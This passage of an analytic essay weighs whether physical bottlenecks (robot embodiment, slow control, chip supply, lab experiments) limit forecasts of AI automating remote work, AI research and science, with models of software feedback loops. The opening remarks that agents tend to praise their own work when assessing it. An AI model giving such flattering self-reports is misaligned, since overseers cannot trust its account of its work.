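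An agent writing code can usually undo a mistake by restoring the previous version, unlike a robot that has dropped a glass. But it may not notice the mistake, since agents tend to praise their own work when they assess it. The doubt about reliability applies in full where nobody can undo an error or check the result, as when an agent transfers money or reports a false finding that others build on. It applies much less to an agent that runs a thousand training experiments and keeps the best. It also gives little reason to discount some dangers, because a hacking agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may do a lot of damage.

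### Does intelligence need a body?

The embodiment thesis holds that acting, sensing and thinking are one process. If true, it would count more directly against AI without a body than the roboticist's other doubts. New Atlas' *Will AI need a body to come close to human-like intelligence?* traces the thesis to the failures of early AI, which treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols. Robots built on that principle coped badly with messy surroundings, and some researchers came to the thesis by turning to animals, which learn by moving and sensing.

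The article makes claims of very different strength. The roboticist Cecilia Laschi points out that a human knee gives a little on uneven ground, so the walker adjusts without using the brain. That is a good reason to build softer robots, but it has no bearing on whether a machine can prove a theorem. A stronger claim is that some knowledge comes only from handling things, such as what an apple is like when you squeeze it or watch it rot. The strongest is that general intelligence can't develop without a body. Rolf Pfeifer of the University of Zurich's AI laboratory comes close to this claim when he says that brains have always developed in bodies that had to survive. Giulio Sandini, a professor of bioengineering, says that a machine with human-like intelligence "has to be able to acquire its own experiences".

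Pfeifer is right about brains, but every brain comes from evolution, which had no way of producing one without a body. We can't infer from his observation whether engineers have another way. New Atlas also cites a study from Apple in which language models that reason step by step failed on harder puzzles, even with computing power to spare. The study showed a limit of those models, but not that a machine with a body would have solved the puzzles. Models without bodies have since begun to settle open questions in mathematics.

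A better test is whether a model with no body does worse at physical tasks than models that learned from robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects such comparisons. On RoboDojo, Astra sent movement commands directly to a simulated robot and succeeded in 22% of attempts, which beat all 40 publicly listed programs trained for that kind of work, although the researchers gave it written recipes for the tasks. On a set of tasks that require memory, it reached 92%, against 61% for the best previous entry. But *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that Astra fell well behind trained programs on another benchmark, RoboCasa GR1, and concludes that good general reasoning doesn't ensure reliable control of a particular body. In a test in simulated houses, the best of nine models found its target in 65% of episodes but completed the task in only 17%, and the failures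 came from models losing track of their own bodies.

This counts against the strong claim, because the model without a body often did better than the ones trained on robots' movements. The comparison is imperfect, though, since Astra may have learned a good deal from pictures of people's and robots' bodies. The results fit the weaker claim, that some knowledge depends on handling things, fairly well, because it predicts mistakes like losing track of one's own body.

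Brooks, who has worked on embodied intelligence for forty years, holds a narrower version of the thesis than Pfeifer. Since 1991 he has distinguished a situated machine, which responds to its surroundings instead of to an abstract description, from an embodied one, which has a body and feels the effects of its own actions. A talking robot face that responds to people's expressions is situated but hardly embodied. He says that robots working among people must be both, such as one that has to control a closing door and steady a frail person, but he doesn't say this of a program that writes code. On his definitions, an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and changes its approach is arguably situated, although its surroundings are a computer. It also gets experience of its own, which is what Sandini asks for.

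The thesis could still lower forecasts of AI that does all remote work, because some remote jobs involve physical things. A mechanical engineer has to picture how parts move, and someone guiding a technician by video has to know what a stuck bolt feels like. On a test of spatial understanding, Astra scored about 60, while people scored 79 on a sample of the same questions. The forecaster might lower her probability for all remote work by a few percentage points, but she has no comparable reason to change a forecast of AI that does AI research.

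### Could such an AI steer a robot?

Operating a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could replace the human operator of any robot that can be operated this way. Binder concludes from this, as described earlier, that such AI will bring capable robots with it. A roboticist can use the same premise to argue that no AI can yet do every remote job, because robots still do badly without a person at the controls.

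Machines have long done skilled work under the control of skilled operators. Binder mentions remote arms that have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, submersibles that built underwater structures, and surgery. He adds that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, so crude hands may be enough when a capable mind controls them.

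People also seem to learn such controls quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* puts a newcomer at "passable within a few hours and proficient within months", and a reader commenting on the article in Inference Magazine also says hours rather than years. Neither cites a measurement, and the time surely depends on the task. Current AI doesn't learn this way. In the tests reported in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra studied recorded demonstrations and wrote itself notes and programs, which helped a lot on similar tasks but much less on unfamiliar ones. An AI that can't pick up a new tool in an afternoon would also struggle in many office jobs, so this failure is relevant to remote work.

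Reaction time is a more serious problem for the premise. People begin to tighten their grip about 74 milliseconds after an object starts to slip, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, while Astra took over 18 seconds per decision when it controlled a robot directly. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that a 30-second simulated humanoid walk took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each. The researchers paused the simulation during these calls, which took roughly two and three-quarter hours in total. In a simulated city, models drove their robots safely to the goal on 20% of the hardest routes when the simulation paused while they made decisions, and on under 1% when it kept running.

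Even human operators tolerate very little delay. MIT Technology Review's *The Avatar Economy* (2012) put the limit for operating a robot remotely at 1,800 miles, because the lag beyond that distance might confuse the operator. A signal in optical fibre covers that distance and back in about 30 milliseconds. Astra's 18 seconds is about 600 times as long.

One reply is that people also control their grip by reflex. A robot can use fast programs for balance and grasping while a slow model decides what to do next. Astra has worked this way with a fast walking controller on a real humanoid. Another reply is that remote work also has deadlines. An AI that needs 18 seconds to respond could not interpret a phone call or direct air traffic, so it can't do every remote job. Slowness therefore doesn't refute the premise, but it shows how demanding the word "every" is. An AI that does 90% of remote tasks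 might still be unable to do the ones that resemble steering a robot.

The backward inference also requires that the AI caused the robot's failure. A forecaster can check this by looking at whether a person steering the same machine succeeds. If so, the AI lacks a skill or is too slow, and its failure is evidence about remote work. If the person also fails, the machine is the cause, and the failure isn't evidence about AI without a body. Companies tend to put a person at the controls for live demonstrations, which suggests that the AI is often the limitation.

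Robot control has improved along with general ability. With the same set-up on RoboDojo, the previous generation of model succeeded in under 1% of attempts, while Astra succeeded in 22%. This supports Binder's view that the two develop together, and makes today's failures weak evidence about the 2030s.

For AI that only automates AI research, the inference is much weaker, because that work doesn't require quick reactions or a sense of where one's arms are. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* concedes that an AI limited to programming and paperwork is "not a logical impossibility" but considers it unlikely. AI is much better at coding than at using a computer by clicking around a screen, which suggests that progress has been this uneven.

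This difference changes the result of the earlier arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster gives capable robots a 10% chance by 2040. If she is 90% sure they would follow AI that does all remote work by 2035, she can give that AI at most an 11% chance. If she thinks they are only 30% likely to follow AI that does AI research by 2035, the limit for that AI is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. If she puts that likelihood at 10% or less, the roboticist's doubt doesn't limit her forecast. Whether automated researchers would speed up robotics enough to raise the 30% depends on laboratories and factories.

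### One roboticist's record

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most were that something would happen no earlier than a given year. The table lists some of them with his own verdicts, taken from his January 2026 scorecard and his review in *House Cleaning* later that year.

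| Physical | Cognitive |
|---|---|
| Robots that can get around almost any US home: laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026. He has seen none, and considers his dates for products (2030 and 2035) "in real danger" | A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models, in 2023, as a success |
| Robots that help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed: no earlier than 2028. He counts this as right already and now expects a much longer wait | A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repetition: products in 2025. He says half of it happened, and that he was too optimistic about the rest |
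| Robots that carry a parcel from the van into the house: in use no earlier than 2028. Right already, since nobody has shown a plausible demonstration | Press and researchers stop using the Turing test as a measure of progress: no earlier than 2022. He says this has happened |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities: no earlier than 2028. Right already, even if cars with remote human help count | An AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse: no earlier than 2030. Still open |

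Brooks's record in the physical column is impressive. People called him a pessimist in 2018, but progress was slower than he predicted. He deserves less credit than that suggests, because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something arrives early, which favors cautious forecasters. He also made it easy to check that robots were late but said less about when they would arrive. Still, he was right to disbelieve the many companies that promised these machines sooner.

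Brooks's predictions about cognitive abilities are fewer and vaguer. In his scorecard, he asks himself whether he saw language models coming and answers "No and yes", because he got the date of the next big thing right but had no idea what it would be. Even his claim about the date is questionable. He predicted something beyond deep learning, and that the popular press would be announcing the end of the deep-learning era by 2020, but language models are deep learning on a much larger scale, as he explains in the same scorecard. He made no predictions in 2018 about AI writing software or proving theorems, so his record doesn't show how well he judges such things.

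The one surprise he has admitted was about hardware. He did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, an increase of about 38% a year in total flights. So in at least one case, he greatly underestimated how fast a physical technology would spread.

He has also set himself a useful rule, to make predictions only in fields where he knows something. He stated it in 2026, recalling that in 2018 he had nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200 but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. His prediction that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic" next to human hands beyond 2036 clearly fits this rule, but a view on when AI will automate its own research fits it much less clearly.

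### When roboticists disagree, and when to trust them

Roboticists don't all share Brooks's pessimism. *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024), an essay from inside the field, argues that if robots and language models face the same engineering problems, human-level AI should arrive at roughly the same time with or without a body. It compares general-purpose robotics to ChatGPT, which seemed to appear overnight. Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI for robotics?*, doubt that methods that succeed with text and games will transfer readily to robots working among people, and recommend combining learning with older control methods with mathematical guarantees. Brooks thinks the humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching their robots the wrong thing.

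Roboticists largely disagree about whether the methods behind language models will work for movement. Astra's results, which came after Brooks's latest gradings, give each side some support. In simulation, a general-purpose model overtook many specialised ones within weeks. On real robots, it did well at picking things up from a table but struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. Using one real robot arm, AI agents built for programming needed about 30 minutes for tasks that take a person 20 seconds.

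The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things a layperson can check when experts disagree: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, how independent judges rate the experts, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before. Brooks does well on most of these when he talks about robot hands. He started building humanoid robots in 1992, has sold thousands of them to factories, and has a good record. But he also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he may gain if customers lose faith in humanoids. When he talks about how fast AI will change research, other experts disagree with him, he has almost no record, and his argument rests on historical examples that anyone can assess. On that question, his view deserves about as much weight as that of any other well-informed person.

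Binder gives an extreme example of expertise that didn't transfer. Admiral William Leahy, citing his expertise in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never work. Leahy may have known all about conventional explosives, but the bomb depended on a nuclear chain reaction, which was a question for physicists. The example suggests adding a test to Goldman's list, whether the expert works with what would cause the event. A roboticist passes this test for AI that steers machines but not for AI that improves its own training methods. Binder uses the story against people who doubt that AI will automate industry, but it fits that case badly because roboticists do know about factories full of robots.

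One famous mistake also doesn't show how often experts go wrong outside their field. Brooks is not a railway engineer, but in 2018 he predicted that Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at very high speed, would not run a regular service between two cities before 2050. The last companies trying to build it have since closed.

The forecaster can also test the roboticist's reason on a case where she knows the answer. "Software takes twenty years to spread" would have led someone in 2018 to expect programmers at AI companies to still be writing their own code in 2026, but they have largely stopped. "Getting a machine to work at scale is far harder than getting it to work once" would have been right about driverless taxis but less helpful with Falcon 9.

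## Find the physical steps in AI research

Clark's forecast, like most of the bold ones, depends on AI doing AI research. A company that builds language models repeats a cycle. Someone has an idea for a better model, writes the code, trains a model with it, tests the result and releases the model if it is good enough. Most of the work happens on a screen, but every stage needs something physical:

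| Stage | Physical input | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Chips to run the AI that proposes it | None |
| Code | Chips to run the agents that write and debug it | None |
| Training run | Thousands of chips working for weeks or months, with power and cooling | Technicians replace failed parts |
| Evaluation | Chips | Usually none, though a few tests need a laboratory bench or a robot |
| Deployment | More chips, to serve customers | Technicians again |

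The physical inputs to AI research are chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity that runs them. Robots are involved only when a company is building a model to control robots. The research also depends on technicians, but a company that replaced a thousand researchers with a million copies of an AI would not need more technicians if the copies ran on chips it already had.

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

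*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI could produce its own successors with little human direction and still need human infrastructure. Clark's event could therefore happen long before AI is self-sufficient.

### The software feedback loop

In the software feedback loop, AI improves the programs and training methods used to make the next AI, while the stock of chips stays the same. One measure of software progress is how much computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods alone cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, halving it about every nine months.

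If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who improve the software further without anyone having to build anything. But each improvement takes more research than the one before, because good ideas get harder to find. Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, compares these effects using r, the number of times the software's efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

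Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous doubling, and twice as many AI researchers do it. So it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones go like this:

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | All five doublings (32 times better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 24 months | 7.3 years |
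| 1 | the same time | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 7 months | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3 months | 2.8 years |

The loop sustains itself and speeds up when r is above 1, but progress slows when r is below 1, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

For r = 2 the formula also gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which can't happen. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of each cycle of the loop shrinks towards zero, however large the improvements are. Training a leading model takes months, so chips limit the speed of the loop even if it needs no physical labour. A company could speed up the loop by training smaller models or updating an existing one, but each cycle would still take some time.

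Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the evidence favours feedback strong enough to overcome diminishing returns (r above 1), but that evidence is thin. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that past estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give r a substantial chance of being above 1, but the ranges also extend well below it. The estimates rely on proxies such as counts of published papers, which miss ideas borrowed from other fields.

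### Does a fixed stock of chips stop the loop?

The table assumes that research needs only researchers, but they also need chips to run experiments. A million AI researchers sharing one stock of chips may spend most of their time waiting to use them. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) thinks a software-only acceleration would probably fizzle out for this reason. He adds that many of the most important software improvements work only at large scale, so researchers without more chips could neither find them nor benefit from them.

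Erdil also doubts that AI will take over AI research much sooner than remote work in general, because a researcher's job contains a lot of messy detail besides writing code and interpreting results. This part of his case has since weakened, because AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, although GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that involve the kind of messy detail he had in mind. Erdil calls his arguments "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, for at least a few consecutive months in the next decade, software progress runs ten times faster while the stock of chips no more than doubles.

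Economists would put the objection in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Davidson replies to the objection, uses a standard formula:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The weight α says how much computing matters relative to labour, and ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). With α at 0.5 and computing power fixed, the formula gives these speeds as multiples of today's:

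| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI, arguing the sceptical side, used an estimate from US manufacturing equivalent to the second row. In that row, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would speed up software less than sixfold.

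Davidson thinks such figures tell us little about AI research. They come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but the loop would change it by factors of thousands. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would go about six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. He also finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, given how much a huge and capable workforce could do by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and tuning every part of the system. So he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

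That last argument is an intuition, though he has checked it with AI researchers. The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on labour, which he sets at 0.5 for convenience. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, α should equal labour's share of the budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. That would put α near two thirds, and the ceiling, α^(1/ρ), would fall from 5.7 to 2.8 in the second row and from 32 to 7.6 in the third. This correction helps the sceptics, though someone who shares Davidson's intuition could reply that ρ must then be even closer to 0.

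Davidson's argument about experiments is more persuasive. Research needs experiments, and more efficient software reduces the computing each one needs, so the loop increases both inputs at once. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that a fixed stock of chips limits how many of those can be run. Davidson replies that such experiments have been getting scarcer for a decade without slowing progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in the computing used for the largest runs at about 4.5-fold a year. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, as one recent estimate suggests, the number of such runs it could support falls by about a quarter every year.

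Still, the total number of chips was rising throughout, and nobody has observed software progress continuing while that number stayed constant. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances needed a great deal of computing to develop and validate, and couldn't simply be scaled up from small versions. This supports Erdil, but it could also be a result of the boom in chips, because companies that expect more chips every year have strong reason to look for methods that work well at scale and little reason to look for others.

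Two economists have tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to measure how well labour substitutes for computing in AI research, but their findings were inconclusive. An AI company could answer much of this question by randomly giving some research teams extra staff and others extra chips, but that would be expensive.

For now the only odds are personal estimates. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software improves by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. At the threefold yearly improvement in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that would normally take over ten years, so he and Erdil have roughly the same speed in mind. Davidson's acceleration has to last much longer than Erdil's few months, yet he thinks it is at least as likely. Some of the difference arises because he doesn't set a date by which it must happen. In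 *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he and Tom Houlden expect the loop to run for several orders of magnitude of software progress, whereas Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt it would last for more than one.

### Data from outside the data centre

A roboticist may recognise another objection, that the self-improvement loop will run short of data about the world. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) summarises one version, in which self-improvement can go no faster than the slowest physical process needed to check an improvement. Checking a better training method, for example, requires a training run.

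Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing and less data, so the loop doesn't need a growing supply of data. If AI invented a method that learned from a few examples, the method would probably work on real tasks too. This seems right if such a method exists. But the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most past progress in algorithms was really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text, and that filtering can only be done once.

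The loop could also sustain itself while improving only some abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates narrow abilities, which help AI optimise algorithms, from broad abilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI might improve quickly at programming, mathematics and anything else a computer can check, but slowly at everything else. In that case, a shortage of data about the world could still delay Transformative AI that depends on broad abilities.

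### Does the loop sustain itself now?

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight fellow economists tried to answer this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026. They call progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition has three factors, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- the return to research, which is r
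- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient

They put r at about 1, because research effort and software efficiency have both grown roughly threefold a year. They put the third factor at 6.5, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The second factor then has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or 0.15. This means that each extra point on the index, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must make AI research about 15% more productive.

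One estimate of how much each point now adds to engineers' productivity compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 4^(1/16), or about 9% a point. For each point to add 15%, the total gain would have to be more than ninefold.

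The real figure is probably below 9%, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them and because research also needs chips, but it has been rising. The threshold is uncertain too. If r were 1.5, it would drop to about 10%, close to the present estimate, and if r were 0.7, it would rise to 22%. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A fair reading of their result is that the figure hasn't reached the threshold yet, but the evidence for this is weak.

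A loop that starts accelerating also doesn't have to keep accelerating. AI may speed up one part of model-building and leave another untouched. The untouched part then becomes a weak link, an essential task that limits total output. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps harvest apples by picking the low-hanging ones. A burst of progress may end once the agent has made the easy improvements.

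### What the laboratories report

Most evidence on how far AI has automated AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's index of how much of its research AI leads stood at 26% in August, but it relies on ratings by the company's own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who first copied snippets from chatbots and later handed whole files to agents. The company also says each engineer now merges about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research.

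OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help, according to Help Net Security. An OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog shows that the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart doesn't show what researchers get for the money.

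METR has a measure from outside the companies. People compete in public to train a small language model in the least time, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that METR gave six AI models a heavily optimised version from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 trying to improve it. The models added little. People need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, mostly spent on ideas that fail. The test predates GPT-6 Astra, and progress on a task that people have already optimised heavily may be a poor guide to progress on newer problems. Still, the result is a reason to discount the companies' figures.

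### Chip factories and power stations

If the software loop does not sustain itself, AI research will depend on getting more chips, as it largely does today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, that better algorithms are worth a further factor of three, and that improvements made after the main training run may be worth another three. On a logarithmic scale, extra computing accounts for about two fifths of the growth if the last factor is counted and about three fifths if it is not. A forecaster who expects the supply of chips to stall should therefore expect to lose about half of the progress, or more if new algorithms work only at larger scale.

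AI can also design better chips, which is work done on a computer, and a company that earns more from its AI can buy more chips. This longer feedback loop depends on factories and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect it to start later and run more slowly than the software loop, partly because a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI model takes to train. They expect it to feed back into AI research by supplying more energy and chips. How quickly robots could build the factories is a question about industry in general.

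People still do much of the work of mining quartz, building chip plants, installing the machines and repairing power lines. In their debate on self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee discussed TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Lee guesses that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks and keep people for when a machine goes wrong. Fixing it requires someone who is willing to work the night shift and knows which settings that particular machine needs. Cotra and Lee agree that companies would profit from building more plants, but Lee doubts that replacing the staff would make an existing plant run much faster. He suspects that the main obstacle to building plants in America is that the experts in Taiwan know things that are hard to write down.

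Cotra has two answers. Because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, training AI on what the Taiwanese workers know will be profitable. A sufficiently capable AI might also teach itself the job by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and learning from its mistakes.

Neither answer strictly requires robots. An AI that had the knowledge could instruct an ordinary technician through an earpiece, and human labour directed this way might ease a shortage of experts. Getting the knowledge would be harder, because the AI would need records from working plants, and their owners guard those closely. Experimenting on a production line is also slow and wastes expensive material. So a lack of tacit knowledge could hold back a purely cognitive AI for years, even if it had plenty of people to direct.

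Other delays come from local opposition rather than from limits on physical work or knowledge. Such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over the last three years total $85 billion.

### Whose doubt counts

A roboticist's expertise applies to very little of this. AI researchers can best judge whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, and economists who study research can help estimate r. Process engineers and suppliers of chip-making machines know how much of the craft could be taught. Power engineers know how long a grid connection takes, and local officials know whether a data centre will get permission. Lee says he doesn't know enough about the semiconductor industry to hold a strong view.

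Roboticists could say whether a machine might do the night-shift technician's repairs. Their answer would matter to a forecaster if a shortage of technicians were limiting the supply of chips, but nobody in the debate showed that it is. Cotra wants someone to map how much of TSMC's work is already automated, and that map would answer the question better than a robot demonstration.

Suppose a roboticist tells the forecaster that no robot will service a chip-making machine before 2045. Clark's forecast for 2028 relies on chips that people are already making in plants that people already maintain, so the forecaster should not change it. If she also forecasts that the stock of chips will grow tenfold a year in the 2030s, instead of the present 3.3-fold, the roboticist has given her a reason to check who would staff the plants.

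## Find the physical steps in laboratory science

AI research needs chips and very little manual work, but most other sciences need somebody to mix, grow, heat or measure something. The amount of this physical work varies widely between fields. A forecast that AI will speed up "science" therefore covers both fields where a roboticist's doubts hardly matter and fields where one experiment takes years. The table orders six kinds of research roughly by how much of the work happens away from a computer.

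| Research | Work away from the computer | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Almost none | Finding proofs and checking them |
| Computer simulation | None until someone tests the prediction | Computing power and the accuracy of the model |
| Protein design | Making the protein and measuring what it does | Rounds of making and testing |
| Wet-lab biology (work with cells, liquids and animals) | Most of each experiment | How fast living things grow, and how often experiments fail |
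| Materials | Making a sample and finding out what it is | Synthesis and measurement |
| Clinical trials | Treating patients and following them up | How soon benefits and harms appear, and regulators |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* ranks fields in a similar order. It predicts that abundant AI labour will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most. Particle physics and drug development would speed up much less because their experiments are slow or expensive.

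### Mathematics and simulation

OpenAI's release of mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 is a case with almost no physical step. An AI can propose a proof, find the mistake and try again thousands of times without a laboratory, and a program can check every line of a proof written in a formal language. Once mathematicians or proof-checking programs have gone through them, the manuscripts are evidence of how well AI does mathematics, but not of how fast it would advance a field in which testing one idea takes a month. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), published eight months before the release, says that people can often evaluate ideas in mathematics and physics without touching the physical world, while biology has to go through the lab.

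Simulation requires almost as little physical work as mathematics. *Autonomous heterogeneous catalyst discovery with a self-evolving multi-agent digital twin* (2026) describes eight AI agents that use 27 scientific programs to simulate catalysts, the materials that speed up chemical reactions. A user supplies a crystal structure and a plain-language description of the reaction, and the agents predict reaction rates with no manual step. At one difficult stage, a memory of earlier attempts raised the agents' success rate from 41% to 84% across 600 surfaces. Success here means completing the calculation, and someone would still have to make the catalyst to find out whether it works.

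### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the sceptical argument its name in 2008 in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He uses the word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was criticising a scenario in which an AI smarter than people works out within hours how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories that make protein fragments, and has self-assembling nanotechnology two days later. Kelly thought "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

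Kelly argues that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading the existing research, because the data needed don't exist yet. Experiments have to produce them, and those experiments can't go faster than a cell's metabolism. Simulations can run as fast as anyone likes, but they still have to be tested against real cells at that pace. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Elsewhere on The Technium, he adds that clever people tend to credit their success to intelligence and overlook data, experience and creativity.

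AI has since done something close to the first step of the scenario he mocked. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of folded proteins well enough that its creators won a Nobel Prize. Both sides can cite it as evidence, because it outperformed decades of physical modelling but learned from structures that experimenters had measured over those same decades.

### Amodei's limiting factors

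Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, accepts much of this. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It has no body, but it can run laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people what to do. He lists five things that would still limit it:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and hardware
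- missing data, as in particle physics
- complexity that nobody can predict, as in chaotic systems
- constraints from people, such as laws on clinical trials
- the laws of physics

Even so, he expects such an AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive over half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks more talent would multiply their number by ten or more, because the same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and small budgets are often enough. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one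 another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

He limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because experiments take a certain amount of time and people have to repeat them a certain number of times. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. More copies of the AI can pursue more projects in parallel, but they can't shorten a sequence in which each experiment depends on the last.

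### Where they disagree

Kelly and Amodei both reject the idea of a transformation within days, expect AI to speed up science, and say that cells set a minimum time for an experiment. They disagree about how many experiments have to happen one after another, and about how much anyone could still discover from what biologists already know. Kelly believes that thinking may be only a small part of science and that extending human life indefinitely would take many generations of experiments, while Amodei thinks a few tries are often enough.

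*Think Twice* (2013), an early reply to Kelly, supports Amodei's side with older examples. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but nobody flew one until 1783. Lenses existed for over two thousand years before anyone built a microscope good enough to see cells. If people overlook so much, a better thinker might need ten experiments where we need a thousand.

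These examples are weaker than they look, because the missing idea is obvious only afterwards. In the 1990s, CRISPR was one of many odd features of bacteria, and even a cleverer biologist would have had to know which one was worth years of work. The scientists who make repeated discoveries may have better laboratories and students as well as better ideas. Amodei does establish that missing ideas cause some of the delay, but his factor of ten is, as he says, a guess, and he has a commercial interest because his company would sell the AI.

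### What instant thinking does to a project

Suppose a biology project takes 100 weeks, of which 60 go on thinking (planning, analysing and deciding what to do next) and 40 on work at the bench. If AI made the thinking instant, the bench work would still take 40 weeks, so the project would go 100 / 40 = 2.5 times faster. More generally, if b is the share of the time spent at the bench and AI makes the thinking s times faster,

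speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b) / s)

With b at 0.4, thinking ten times faster gives a speed-up of 2.2, and no amount of intelligence gives more than 2.5.

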